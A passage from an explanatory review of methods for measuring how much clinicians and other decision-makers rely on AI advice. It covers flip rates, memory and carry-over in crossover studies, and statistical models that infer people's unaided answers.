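The choice of cases affects what a study can measure. The FDA allows researchers to add patients with the disease, or hard cases, but warns that readers may notice and change how they read. It advises against choosing cases by how the software performs on them. That is sensible for measuring the software's overall benefit, but may leave too few AI errors to measure the harm from wrong advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* deliberately included false alarms,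 four in one set of brain scans and six in the other. Nine readers saw each set once with the AI and once without, on average 45 days apart. The researchers first showed them five correct AI findings to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the scan. Both steps could increase reliance, so the results may not apply to clinicians who look at the scan first.

### When people contradict themselves

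Suppose clinicians change 10% of their answers on a second reading even without advice, and the AI's advice has no effect. In the running example, the AI is right on 800 cases. Without advice, the clinicians are right on 600 of these and wrong on 200. In the session with advice, 80 answers change. If accuracy stays the same, 40 change from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. A researcher comparing the sessions would wrongly conclude that the advice had corrected 40 of the 200 errors, a correction rate of 20%.

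Among the 200 cases where the AI is wrong, 20 answers change, and the advice appears to turn 10 of 140 right answers wrong, or 7%. The estimated effect on accuracy is still zero, which is correct. Inconsistency distorts only the counts of switches, which are the main reason to repeat the cases.

A flip rate of 10% is realistic for clinicians. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* (Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues, 2022) analysed two sets of repeat readings. In one, 102 radiologists read up to 109 mammograms twice, three to nine months apart, and the median radiologist changed 21% of diagnoses. In the other, 13 physicians read 300 images of the lower spine twice, three months apart, and typically changed 13%.

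People often change their answers after only a day. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,441 pairs of readings by pathologists on a two-day course. The pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells that carried PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. On the second day, 8.6% of readings crossed the 50% cutoff (3.9% moved above it and 4.7% below), and 4.1% crossed the 1% cutoff. The course included many cases near the cutoffs, which would make changes more likely than in routine work.

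Consistency also varies between people and diagnoses. In *Can we improve the diagnosis of invasion in encapsulated follicular-patterned thyroid tumors?*, three experts scored 69 lesions twice and changed 17%, 7% and 1% of their answers on a two-way classification. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier research in which pathologists re-read biopsies after six months and repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign samples with abnormal cells.

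Litvinova and colleagues explain why people change their answers more often on some cases than on others. If a person has probability P of getting a case right each time, two of their answers differ with probability 2P(1 − P). This is zero for a case that the person always gets right or always gets wrong, and 50% for a case that they are equally likely to get right or wrong. The 75% accuracy and 10% flip rate in the example would arise if people always got 65% of cases right, always got 15% wrong, and guessed on the other 20%. In both their datasets, individuals changed their answers most often on the cases where experts disagreed with one another.

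A flip rate from easy cases would therefore be too low for hard ones. Researchers need separate rates for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, because the AI may make most of its mistakes on scans that people are also unsure about.

### Adding a second unaided reading

To measure inconsistency, researchers can have people read some cases without the advice in both sessions. Let s be the share of first-session errors that become right in a second session with the advice, and f the share that become right in a second session without it. The correction rate is then

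(s − f) ÷ (1 − f).

The numerator removes the errors that would have disappeared anyway, and the denominator leaves only the errors the advice could still correct. For useless advice, s and f are both 20%, so the result is zero. The same formula gives the induced-error rate if s and f are instead the shares of right answers that become wrong.

Suppose the advice works as in the running example, and its effect on a decision doesn't depend on the person's answer in the first session. The table shows what researchers would find with a 10% flip rate.

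| | Correction rate | Induced-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 45% | 25% |
| Comparing the two sessions directly | 56% | 30% |
| Using the formula | 45% | 24% |
| Range without assuming a monotonic response | 40% to 76% | 23% to 37% |

The formula assumes a monotonic response. It also applies only to cases that the person got wrong (or right) the first time. If people accept advice more readily on doubtful cases, the rate for all errors will differ from the rate for these cases.

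The range in the last row needs neither assumption. It comes from grouping cases by whether the first answer was right, just as the earlier example grouped scans by whether they were clear or blurred. Of the 200 cases that people first got wrong, 40 would be right in a second unaided session and 111 are right with the advice, so the advice corrected between 71 and 111 errors. Of the 600 that people first got right, 560 would be right again without the advice and 569 are right with it, so the advice corrected between 9 and 40 errors. In total, the advice corrected between 80 and 151 of the 200 errors that people would make in a second unaided session. Without the first answers, the range would be 80 to 200. The more consistent people are, the narrower the range.

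All these calculations assume that the second unaided reading shows what people would have answered in the assisted session if they hadn't seen the advice. The second unaided reading and the assisted reading should therefore come equally long after the first reading, and people should have had the same practice and the same exposure to the AI before each. Randomly choosing which cases to repeat without advice makes the cases comparable. Estimating a 20% flip rate among errors to within 5 points takes about 246 errors, or 1,230 extra unaided readings in the running example, even if the readings are independent.

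### Remembering the cases

Memory can hide how much clinicians rely on the advice. If they remember their unaided answers and repeat them when the advice appears, they will seem to ignore it. If they saw the advice first, they may remember what the AI recommended and give the same answer in the unaided session. Memory also makes people look more consistent than they would be on a fresh reading, so a short gap between sessions may make the flip rate too low.

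Researchers don't agree on how long to wait between the two decisions. Haygood and colleagues reviewed a set of experiments and found a median gap of 14 days, with no gap in six of them. They suggest seven weeks, because an earlier experiment found no conscious memory of the images after 50 days. More recently, *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* used one-week gaps, while *Bringing light to the reading room* used gaps of more than six months.

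Asking people whether they remember a case is an unreliable way to tell whether they have seen it before. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, had 33 radiologists read ten chest X-rays. At least a day later (median 35 hours), the radiologists saw new X-rays of six of the same patients, mixed with X-rays of six patients they hadn't seen. They said they remembered 50% of the repeat patients, but also 20% of the new ones. Excluding every case that felt familiar would have removed a fifth of the new cases and kept half of the repeats. Identical images might be easier to recognise than new images of the same patient, but ten cases are easier to remember than several hundred.

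### Learning from the AI

Waiting longer may make people forget particular scans, but it doesn't necessarily remove a skill they learned from the AI. Researchers call the effect of earlier advice on later unaided decisions carry-over. He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Tool and tutor?* by treating AI as both a tool that people use during a task and a trainer that teaches them beforehand.

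The researchers recruited medical trainees with no experience of diagnosing scans. In the first experiment, 336 trainees attended a lecture, worked through ten lung scans in a workshop, and then took a test in which they judged whether the nodules in 30 new scans were cancerous. The researchers randomly assigned them to have AI in the workshop, during the test, in both or in neither. The AI outlined each nodule and estimated the probability that it was cancerous, along with measurements such as volume. It was right on 25 of the 30 test scans.

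| | No AI during the task | AI during the task | Gain from AI during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in the workshop | 67.8% | 75.5% | +7.7 points |
| AI in the workshop | 71.0% | 81.3% | +10.3 points |

Training with the AI raised later unaided accuracy by 3.2 points. Trainees who had worked with the AI also gained more from having it during the task than those who had not, so no single effect of access applied to both groups.

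The second experiment is closer to a crossover. One group of trainees read the first 15 test scans with the AI and the last 15 without it, while a control group read all 30 unaided. On the last 15, the group that had used the AI was right 87.7% of the time and the control group 77.8%. Practice alone can't explain the 9.9-point difference, because both groups had practised on the same number of scans. Memory can't explain it either, because the last 15 scans were new to the trainees.

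A gain that large could hide the effect of the advice in a crossover. Suppose half of the clinicians in the running example have their session with AI advice first and the other half have their unaided session first. Unaided accuracy is 74% for those who haven't yet used the AI and 84% for those who have, which averages 79%. Accuracy with the advice is also 79%, so the AI would appear to have no effect even though it raised accuracy by 5 points in people who had never used it. Experienced clinicians would probably learn less than trainees who had just heard their first lecture on the subject.

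Exposure to AI may also weaken unaided performance. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging*, a review, cites evidence from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. After the doctors began using AI routinely, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4% before. This is an association, so other changes may have contributed. If the AI did cause the decline, a crossover study that measured unaided performance after exposure would exaggerate the benefit of the advice.

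Carry-over is easier to detect when each clinician spends a whole session either with the AI or without it. The first sessions then form an ordinary randomized trial, because no one has switched conditions yet. Researchers can add a group that reads unaided in both sessions to estimate the skilling effect defined earlier and the flip rate. The design in the FDA guidance mixes aided and unaided cases within each session, so spillover can begin in the first session.

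### The colonoscopy crossover

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, had 21 doctors classify growths in 504 colonoscopy videos, first without an AI diagnosis and then with one. Ten were experts and 11 had performed fewer than 500 colonoscopies. At least two weeks passed before a doctor saw the same video again. In both sessions the software drew a box around the growth, and in the second it also displayed a continuously updated diagnosis of adenoma or non-adenoma. The study therefore measured the effect of the AI's diagnosis, not of its help in finding growths.

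Accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. When the AI gave what the doctors saw as a definite diagnosis, it was right 84.9% of the time. The researchers report the changes as odds ratios, where the odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

- The odds of agreeing with the AI were 3.05 times as high with the advice. A doctor who agreed on 75% of growths unaided would then agree on about 90%.
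- When the AI was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 3.48 times as high.
- When the AI was wrong, the odds of a correct diagnosis fell to 0.54 times their unaided level. Unaided accuracy of 50% on such growths would drop to about 35%.

The paper describes the overall odds ratio of 1.39 as seven correct diagnoses with AI for every five without it, but this treats a ratio of odds as a ratio of counts. The actual accuracies work out to about 5.2 correct diagnoses with AI for every five without it.

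Because the order was fixed, practice could explain part of the gain. But it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, since practice wouldn't normally make doctors less accurate on exactly the growths the AI got wrong.

The switches are harder to interpret. The doctors' first diagnoses conflicted with the AI's in 1,524 cases, and in 69% of these they gave the AI's answer in the second session. The doctors did no second unaided reading, so nobody knows how many of these answers would have changed anyway. These conflicts made up about 17% of the comparisons. If 10% of all answers changed by chance, half of them to the AI's answer, chance alone would produce a switch to the AI's answer in about 29% of the conflicts. The formula above would then reduce the switching rate from 69% to 56%, which is still a strong influence. The same doctors made a quarter of the choices behind the pooled acceptance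 rates in *Beyond AI advice*, so chance changes may have raised those rates too.

Reverberi and colleagues conclude that doctors weighted their own opinion and the AI's by how reliable each seemed. They base this on how often doctors switched at different levels of confidence:

| Switched to the AI's answer when confidence was | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's confidence in the first diagnosis | 70% | 74% | 67% | 60% |
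| AI's confidence, as the doctor judged it | 28% | 44% | 83% | 89% |

The doctors' own confidence made only a modest difference, and some of that could be inconsistency, because people change uncertain answers more often even without advice. The AI's apparent confidence mattered much more. The AI was also right more often when it seemed confident, from 67% of the time when doctors rated its confidence very low to 91% when they rated it very high. But doctors gave these ratings in the same session as their final diagnosis, so some may have rated the AI as more confident because they had decided to agree with it.

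Wrong advice harmed the experts more than the less experienced doctors, with odds ratios of 0.45 and 0.63. The researchers suggest that experts were more willing to accept a false warning of an adenoma because missing a real one is worse. Counting every error equally would treat that caution as poor judgement.

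## Inferring unaided answers from ability and case difficulty

When a person's unaided answer to a case is missing, other decisions can help predict it. A radiologist who reads most scans correctly would probably have got an easy one right without advice. Researchers can use this reasoning in a statistical model if each person answers some cases unaided and several people answer each case unaided. Nobody has to decide the same case twice or answer a case before seeing advice on it.

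Tejeda and colleagues developed such a model for people who see the AI's advice together with the case. It first estimates how likely each possible unaided answer was and then how often people switch from their own answer to the AI's.

### Predicting the unaided answer

The first part of the model uses only decisions made without advice. It comes from item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. If θ is the probability that a person gets a case right unaided, then

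log[θ ÷ (1 − θ)] = s × a − d,

where a is the person's ability, d is the difficulty of the case, and s is how sharply the case separates able people from less able ones.

Suppose s is 1. Someone with an ability of 0.5 has a 60% chance of getting a case of difficulty 0.1 right, and a 20% chance on a case of difficulty 1.9. Someone with an ability of 1.5 has an 80% chance on the easier case.

The model also needs the probability of each wrong answer. It assumes that a person who answers wrongly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. With 16 options and θ at 60%, each of the 15 wrong answers has a probability of 2.7%.

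Participants rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the model predicts this rating too. It adds random noise to θ and compares the result with two cutoffs, which differ from person to person.

### Keeping an answer or adopting the AI's

The second part of the model describes decisions made with advice. People who would have given the AI's answer unaided keep it, while others switch to it with probability α, the reliance rate, and otherwise keep their own answer. The model therefore assumes that advice never moves anyone away from the AI's answer (a monotonic response) or to a third answer.

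Let u be the probability that the unaided answer would match the AI's. If the AI is right, u = θ. If the AI is wrong and there are L options, u = (1 − θ) ÷ (L − 1). The probability that the assisted answer matches the AI's is then

u + (1 − u)α.

For example, suppose a person has a 60% chance of being right unaided (θ) and a 50% chance of switching when the advice contradicts their answer (α). If the advice is right, they answer correctly with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. If it is wrong, they answer correctly only if they would have been right unaided and don't switch, so the probability is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

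Tejeda and colleagues let α vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI system. They estimated a separate α for each combination of three levels of human confidence and four levels of AI confidence. They also estimated these values separately for each person, but the model pulls each person's estimates towards the group average because one person provides few decisions for each combination.

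### The probability that advice caused a match

The same quantities give the chance that the advice caused a particular match. In the example with right advice, 60 of every 100 people would have matched the AI anyway. Half of the other 40 switch, so there are 80 matches and the advice caused 20 of them, or 25%. In general, the probability is

(1 − u)α ÷ [u + (1 − u)α].

The share of matches caused by advice depends heavily on the case, even when the person's willingness to switch stays the same. Correct advice caused 3% of matches on an easy case (θ = 95%) and 67% on a hard one (θ = 20%).

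For wrong advice, the number of options also matters. The table keeps θ at 60% and α at 50%.

| Advice | Would match unaided | Match with advice | Matches caused by the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| Wrong, 2 options | 40% | 70% | 43% |
| Wrong, 16 options | 3% | 51% | 95% |
| Wrong, 16 options, half of the person's errors match the AI's | 20% | 60% | 67% |

If a person and the software make mistakes independently, they will rarely pick the same one of 15 wrong answers, so a shared mistake is strong evidence of influence. But people and software often make the same mistakes. If a blurred dog looks like a cat to both, the third row overstates the evidence of influence, and the last row is closer to the truth.

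### The image-classification experiment

Tejeda and colleagues tested the model on 60 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants sorted 256 photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as cat, truck and oven. The researchers had distorted the photographs to varying degrees, and people did little better than chance on the most distorted ones.

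In each of four blocks, participants classified 48 images with AI advice and then 16 without. About 15 people classified a typical image unaided, and 45 with advice. Each person worked with one of three AI classifiers: A was less accurate than people on average, B was about as accurate, and C was more accurate. The screen showed all 16 categories, with darker shading for those the classifier rated more probable. After every image, participants saw the right answer.

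Another 75 people did the same task in a two-stage design, with 192 images each. The researchers could see directly when these people switched answers, so they could compare the switches with the reliance rates that the model inferred for the first group.

| Accuracy with advice | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the advice with the image | 57% | 62% | 68% |
| Answered first | 56% | 61% | 65% |

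The inferred rates followed the same pattern as the observed ones. In both groups, people adopted the AI's answer more often when their own confidence was low, when the AI's confidence was high, and when the classifier was more accurate. The rates differed somewhat between the groups.

This is encouraging, but it's a loose test of the model. The two-stage rates come from different people, and answering first may change how much people rely on the advice, so these rates may differ from the first group's true rates. For a stricter test, researchers could use only the two-stage data, hide most of the first answers from the model, infer how often people switched, and check the result against the hidden answers.

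The researchers also tested the model on decisions they had not used to fit it. It reproduced the main patterns but somewhat underestimated how much the advice improved accuracy.

The task suited the method because most people are experts at recognising everyday objects, and the feedback let them learn when to trust the classifier. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, caution that results from low-stakes tasks requiring little expertise may not carry over to decisions in fields such as healthcare.

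### What determines the estimated reliance rate

The model estimates α as (t − u) ÷ (1 − u), where t is the probability that a person matches the AI with its advice and u is the probability that they would have matched it without. This is the ratio used earlier to compare groups with and without advice, but here the model uses all the unaided answers to estimate u for each person and case. Chance therefore affects the estimate less when few people have judged a case.

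An error in u causes an error in α, especially on easy cases. Suppose people would answer 90% of easy cases correctly unaided and answer 95% correctly when given correct advice. Then α is 50%. If the model estimates their unaided accuracy at 92%, it will estimate α at 38%.

Easy cases also provide little information about reliance, because most people would have answered correctly without the advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar problem in tests where candidates who can't do a task may submit the AI's answer instead. If the AI's answer passes half the time, a task of average difficulty for the candidate provides only a third as much information about their skill as it would without AI.

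Under their formula, the share of information that a decision retains about α equals the probability that the advice caused a match. That share is 25% in the example with right advice, so researchers would need four times as many decisions for the same precision as on cases where nobody would have matched the AI unaided. With 100 decisions like those in the example, the 95% confidence interval for α would extend about 20 points either side of the estimate, even if θ were known exactly.

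In the image experiment, each person made 192 decisions with advice, an average of 16 for each combination of human and AI confidence. Estimates for individuals therefore depend heavily on data from the whole group. The researchers also required reliance to change in only one direction as human confidence increased, so the model could not have shown people relying on the AI most when they were moderately confident.

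The fitting procedure adds another source of error. Tejeda and colleagues describe fitting the unaided decisions first, then treating each person's most probable unaided answers and confidence levels as observed data. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of being right on each of ten cases. We would expect four errors, but the right answer is the most probable one every time, so this shortcut would record ten right answers and leave no errors for right advice to correct. Averaging over the possible unaided answers, as the formula for a match does, avoids this problem. Fitting both parts of the model together would also carry the uncertainty about unaided answers into the estimate of α.

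Researchers can identify the adoption rate α from advised decisions alone, but only under a strong assumption. Suppose people are right 80% of the time when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong. If the two sets of cases are equally difficult and people adopt right and wrong advice at the same rate, only an unaided accuracy θ of 60% and an α of 50% fit both figures. If the adoption rates may differ, many other values fit. For example, people might be right 70% of the time unaided and adopt 33% of right advice and 57% of wrong advice. Unaided decisions allow researchers to estimate the two rates separately.

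### When advice changes effort or attention

The model assumes that people first reach the answer they would have given alone and then decide whether to switch. Guo and colleagues argue that reliance is hard to conceive of without a similar assumption. But someone who can see the AI's answer may look less carefully at the case and never reach the answer they would have given alone.

Suppose people answer 75% of yes-or-no cases correctly without AI. With the AI's answer on the screen, they pay less attention, and their own judgement is right in only 65% of cases. They then adopt the AI's answer in half of the cases where it conflicts with their own judgement.

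| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no AI | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy with advice | 82.5% | 32.5% |
| Reliance rate the model would estimate | 30% | 57% |
| Actual willingness to switch | 50% | 50% |

People are equally willing to switch to right and wrong advice, but a researcher might conclude that they follow wrong advice more readily. The 57% is still the correct induced-error rate, because the advice caused some of the errors by making people less attentive. But if inattention never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the correction rate is 50%, and the model's 30% is too low. In 5 of every 100 cases with right advice, people lost a right answer through inattention and didn't adopt the AI's.

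People who can recognise bad advice produce the opposite pattern, with a higher estimated rate for right advice than for wrong. The two effects can cancel out, so similar estimates don't show that attention stayed the same.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice raised confidence by about 46 points on a 100-point scale and reduced how often people withheld judgement by about 16 percentage points. Confidence reported after seeing advice therefore can't be used as a measure of unaided confidence, which is why Tejeda and colleagues predict unaided confidence from ability and difficulty. Their model has no option for withholding an answer. A study that allowed "I don't know" would have to treat it as another possible unaided response, or it would miss people who answered only because of the AI's advice.

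The model also holds each person's ability and reliance constant throughout the experiment, so it can't detect learning or growing dependence.

### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

In the model, two people who are equally confident and see equally confident advice from the same classifier are equally likely to adopt it, even if one person's advice is right and the other's is wrong. People can still adopt right advice more often overall, because the AI may be more confident when it is right. Suppose that when people disagree with the advice, they adopt it 60% of the time if the AI's confidence is high and 20% of the time if it is low. If the AI is highly confident in 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, they will adopt 52% of the right advice and 32% of the wrong advice. The model can't represent someone who rejects a confident recommendation because the image plainly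 shows something else.

Leaving out this ability can distort the results considerably. In the running example of a thousand decisions, a model with a single reliance rate would fit a rate of about 30%. It would then estimate that the advice corrected 60 errors and caused 42, instead of 90 and 35, and that accuracy rose from 74.0% to 75.8% instead of 79.0%. The same omission might explain why the model underpredicted the benefit of advice in the image experiment, though other errors could have the same effect.

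Researchers can solve this by estimating one rate for right advice and another for wrong advice. In the running example, this gives the same ratios as a control arm, 40% and 21%.

With more than two options, the estimated adoption rate for wrong advice also depends on which mistakes people would have made alone. Suppose people are right 60% of the time unaided, half of their errors match the AI's wrong answer, and they adopt 25% of the wrong advice they disagree with. They would then give the AI's wrong answer 40% of the time. A model that spreads their errors evenly over 15 wrong options would estimate the adoption rate at 38% instead of 25%. Researchers can count the mistakes people make in the control condition, but there are few to count when each image has only 15 unaided answers, as in the image experiment.

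Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed data from Bansal and colleagues that show how much the two rates can differ. In that experiment, people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered LSAT questions. 283 people worked alone, and 1,338 saw the AI's answer and confidence, in most cases with an explanation. We can use the reported averages to work out how often unaided people were right on each set of cases, and then calculate the ratio estimates.

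| Task | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | +6.3 points | −10.9 points | 58% | 14% |
| Beer reviews | +11.3 points | −13.2 points | 58% | 15% |
| LSAT questions | +24.7 points | −14.2 points | 59% | 24% |

A single reliance rate would describe these people poorly. The AI's displayed confidence may have helped them recognise its mistakes, so the gap doesn't by itself contradict a model in which reliance depends on confidence. The AI was wrong on only seven or eight questions in each task, and other questions might have produced quite different rates of reliance on wrong advice.

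Riedl and Weidmann also estimated how much individuals differ in what they call deference. They gave each person one score for overall accuracy and another, for deference, based on how much better the person did when the AI was right than when it was wrong. On two of the three tasks, people varied nearly as much in deference as in overall accuracy. But this model used only decisions made with advice. Someone who reads reviews much as the AI does will tend to be right and wrong on the same reviews, and will score high on deference even if the advice doesn't influence them. To separate influence from similarity, the researchers would need unaided decisions from the same people.

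*Beyond AI advice* uses a signal detection model to convert the rates at which people adopt right and wrong advice into two scores. One measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and the other measures their general tendency to reject advice. The paper's pooled adoption rates, 34% for right advice and 20% for wrong advice, correspond to a discrimination score of about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6 towards rejection. A discrimination score of zero would mean that people couldn't tell right advice from wrong. The two scores help separate a problem that more trust could solve from one that requires better ways of spotting errors, but they are only as reliable as the inferred rates behind them.

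### Extending the model to conversations

A chatbot's advice depends on what the user asks. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. For people who used the chatbot straight away, a simple formula combining unaided accuracy and the AI's own accuracy on each question predicted assisted accuracy with a correlation of only 0.63. Some of the mismatch is noise from having few answers per question. The conversations also mattered, because users sometimes left out information the AI needed and sometimes noticed its mistakes.

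Riedl and Weidmann used these data to fit a model that gives each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI, and gives each question a separate difficulty for each condition. The model doesn't assume that people either keep their own answer or adopt the AI's. The data came from 667 people and 396 questions, with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B as the chatbot. The two abilities correlated at 0.34, or at 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three. Most people answered only three alone, so the uncertainty in a typical person's estimated unaided ability was as large as the differences between people. The researchers therefore make no claims about individuals.

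They also used the model to simulate each person's answers with and without AI:

| Simulated change | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alone, right with AI | 29% | 25% |
| Right alone, wrong with AI | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Right alone, wrong with AI, on questions the AI gets right | 5.6% | 4.8% |

The last row counts errors that Tejeda and colleagues' model rules out. If people lose right answers while working with an AI that answers correctly when tested alone, models in which people can only keep their own answer or adopt the AI's will miss part of the harm. But the AI may have given the user a different answer from the one it gave when tested alone.

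The number of simulated switches also depends on how the model links a person's answers with and without AI, which Riedl and Weidmann don't specify. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of being right both with and without AI. If the simulation draws the two answers independently, the AI will appear to correct an error in 24% of cases and cause one in another 24%, even if it has no effect. If the simulation uses the same random draw for both answers, there will be no switches. Both simulations give the same accuracies, so accuracy data can't be used to tell which one is right.

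Some participants answered each question before using the chatbot, which gives more direct evidence about switching. In 1,395 cases, either their first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The share of right first answers people kept and the share of wrong ones they corrected added up to 1.47. The sum would be 1 if people kept or switched answers regardless of which was right. This is strong evidence that they could often tell which answer was right, at least when they could question the AI and had already tried the problem themselves.

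Hospitals and courts seldom have the data for any of these models. Usually one clinician or judge decides each case, so there are no unaided answers from other people to show how difficult it was. Models such as the one in *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) instead predict a person's unaided choice from the features of the case.

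## Predicting each person's unaided choices from their past decisions

Even where only one person decides each case, a court or hospital may have years of that person's decisions from before the AI arrived. A judge who used to detain most defendants with two missed court dates would probably have gone on doing so. Researchers can turn such habits into predictions in four steps:

1. Collect the person's decisions from before the AI arrived, with the features of each case.
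2. Fit a model that predicts the person's choice from those features.
3. Use the model to predict the unaided choice on each case that the person later decided with advice.
4. Compare the predicted choice with the advice and the actual decision.

If the model predicts "release", the AI recommends "detain" and the judge detains, the advice may have changed the decision, or the model may have been wrong about what the judge would have done without the advice.

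### Learning one person's habits

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, built such models from only 20 decisions per person. Participants read short profiles of American adults and judged whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each participant's answers, turned it into if-then rules, and let the participant edit the rules. They then tested the rules on 20 more cases that 30 participants had decided without AI. The automatic rules predicted 77.5% of these decisions and the edited rules 80.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

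The researchers used the rules to estimate how likely a person was to get a new case right. They took the ten most similar cases with known answers and checked how often the person's rules gave the right answer. They gave less similar cases less weight and assigned the remaining weight a 50% chance of being right. The average estimate for each person correlated with that person's actual accuracy at 0.48.

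In the main experiment, with 289 participants, these estimates determined what the screen showed. One version displayed the person's and the AI's chances of being right, another asked the person to answer first when their chance was higher, and a third hid the AI's recommendation in those cases. Accuracy was between 75% and 77% in these versions, compared with 72% both for people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence and for people working alone.

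Ma and colleagues measured reliance by agreement with the AI's advice, which they acknowledge is a shortcoming. Yet they had a model of each participant's unaided choices, so they could have compared its predictions with the decisions participants made with advice.

Twenty decisions are few for learning a person's habits, so researchers often pull the person's estimate towards the rate for their colleagues. Suppose a radiologist recalled 8 of 20 patients with a certain kind of shadow, while the department recalls 20% of such patients. If the department's rate counts as much as 30 cases, it adds 6 recalls, and the estimate for the radiologist is (8 + 6) ÷ (20 + 30), or 28%. With 80 recalls in 200 cases, the estimate would be 37%, much closer to the radiologist's own rate of 40%.

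Researchers have tested this kind of prediction in chess, where players leave very long records. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020), personal models predicted a player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more accurately than the best model of players in general, but they needed at least 5,000 games per player. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reduced the requirement to 20 games by starting from patterns in other players' moves. Even 20 games contain several hundred moves by one player, and the board shows everything relevant to a move, unlike a patient's record, which leaves out some information relevant to a diagnosis.

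### Modelling the influence of the advice as well

Li, Lu and Yin's *Decoding AI's Nudge* first models unaided judgement, then how advice changes it. Its 202 online participants each judged whether 30 patients had diabetes, using six features such as age and blood glucose. A group of 53 did this without AI advice. The researchers used this group's decisions to estimate how much weight people give each feature and how much those weights vary between people. If nothing else is known about a person, the model uses the average. It correctly predicted 67.3% of unaided decisions in cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of the fitting.

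Each form of assistance then changes the judgement in its own way:

- When people see the recommendation at once, it shifts the weights towards or away from the AI's answer, and the shift is larger when the AI is more confident.
- When people answer first, the model discards weights that don't fit the first answer. It then applies one shift if the AI agrees and another if it disagrees.
- When people see only which features mattered to the AI, they give those features more emphasis.

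Suppose someone's weights give a patient a score of −0.4, which a logistic curve converts to a 40% chance of answering "diabetes". If the AI recommends "diabetes" with 90% confidence and the full shift for this person and patient is 1, the score rises by 0.9 to 0.5, and the chance rises to 62%. A negative shift would represent someone who tends to go against the AI. This model therefore doesn't assume a monotonic response, unlike the one by Tejeda and colleagues.

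The researchers fitted the shifts to half of each person's decisions and predicted the other half. They compared these predictions with those of logistic regression, boosted decision trees, a neural network, a support vector machine and, for immediate advice, a model of expected payoffs.

| Assistance | Final decisions predicted | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | 80.0% | 76.8% |
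| First answer, then advice | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Explanation only | 71.5% | 72.8% |

Predicting final decisions accurately doesn't establish how much the advice influenced them. The model estimates a separate shift in judgement for each person, but assumes that everyone who sees the advice immediately starts from the same average judgement. Like the deference scores described earlier, its estimates can therefore count similarity to the AI as influence. Li, Lu and Yin found that immediate advice had a larger effect on people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking. The AI was right 87% of the time, so these people may have agreed with it more often because they were better at the task.

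*Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) models people as a mixture of two or three types instead of one average person. Each type has its own weights for unaided judgement, perceived penalty for a wrong decision, and sensitivity to the difference in expected payoff between accepting and rejecting the advice. A person can behave like one type on one case and another type on the next. The model assigns types based on similar earlier cases, so it can handle a newcomer, but it makes no special use of a person's own history.

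For decisions about loans, diabetes and incomes, the mixture gave higher probabilities to people's actual choices than any comparison method did. Its yes-or-no predictions were the most accurate only for diabetes, at 77.0% against 75.4% for the best alternative. The best alternative was more accurate for loans (64.6% against 63.2%) and incomes (82.6% against 80.5%).

The mixture also infers unaided judgement from assisted decisions alone. When the researchers tested it on separate unaided decisions from the loan and diabetes tasks, it predicted them about as well as a model trained on unaided data, and better when that model had little data to train on. But in the earlier study, a model trained on unaided diabetes decisions was only 67% accurate, so matching such a model is a modest result. The mixture's inferences also depend on the assumed form of the decision process, as those of the ability-and-difficulty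 model do.

### How prediction errors imitate reliance

Suppose a model correctly predicts 85% of a clinician's right unaided choices and 85% of the wrong ones, and the AI's advice has no effect. In the running example, the AI is right on 800 cases, and the clinician would get 600 of them right and 200 wrong unaided. The model correctly predicts 170 of the 200 errors, but also predicts errors on 90 of the 600 cases the clinician gets right. The clinician answers 90 of these 260 predicted errors correctly, so the advice appears to have corrected 35% of errors.

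False inductions are rarer. Where the AI is wrong, the model predicts that the clinician will be right on 128 cases, and the clinician is actually wrong on 9 of them (7%). Most of the clinician's answers are right, so mispredicting even a small share of those as wrong adds many errors that the clinician didn't make.

The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy, still with advice that does nothing.

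| Unaided choices predicted | Errors apparently corrected | Right answers apparently spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 67%, as in *Decoding AI's Nudge* | 59% | 17% |
| 81%, as in Ma and colleagues | 42% | 9% |
| 85% | 35% | 7% |
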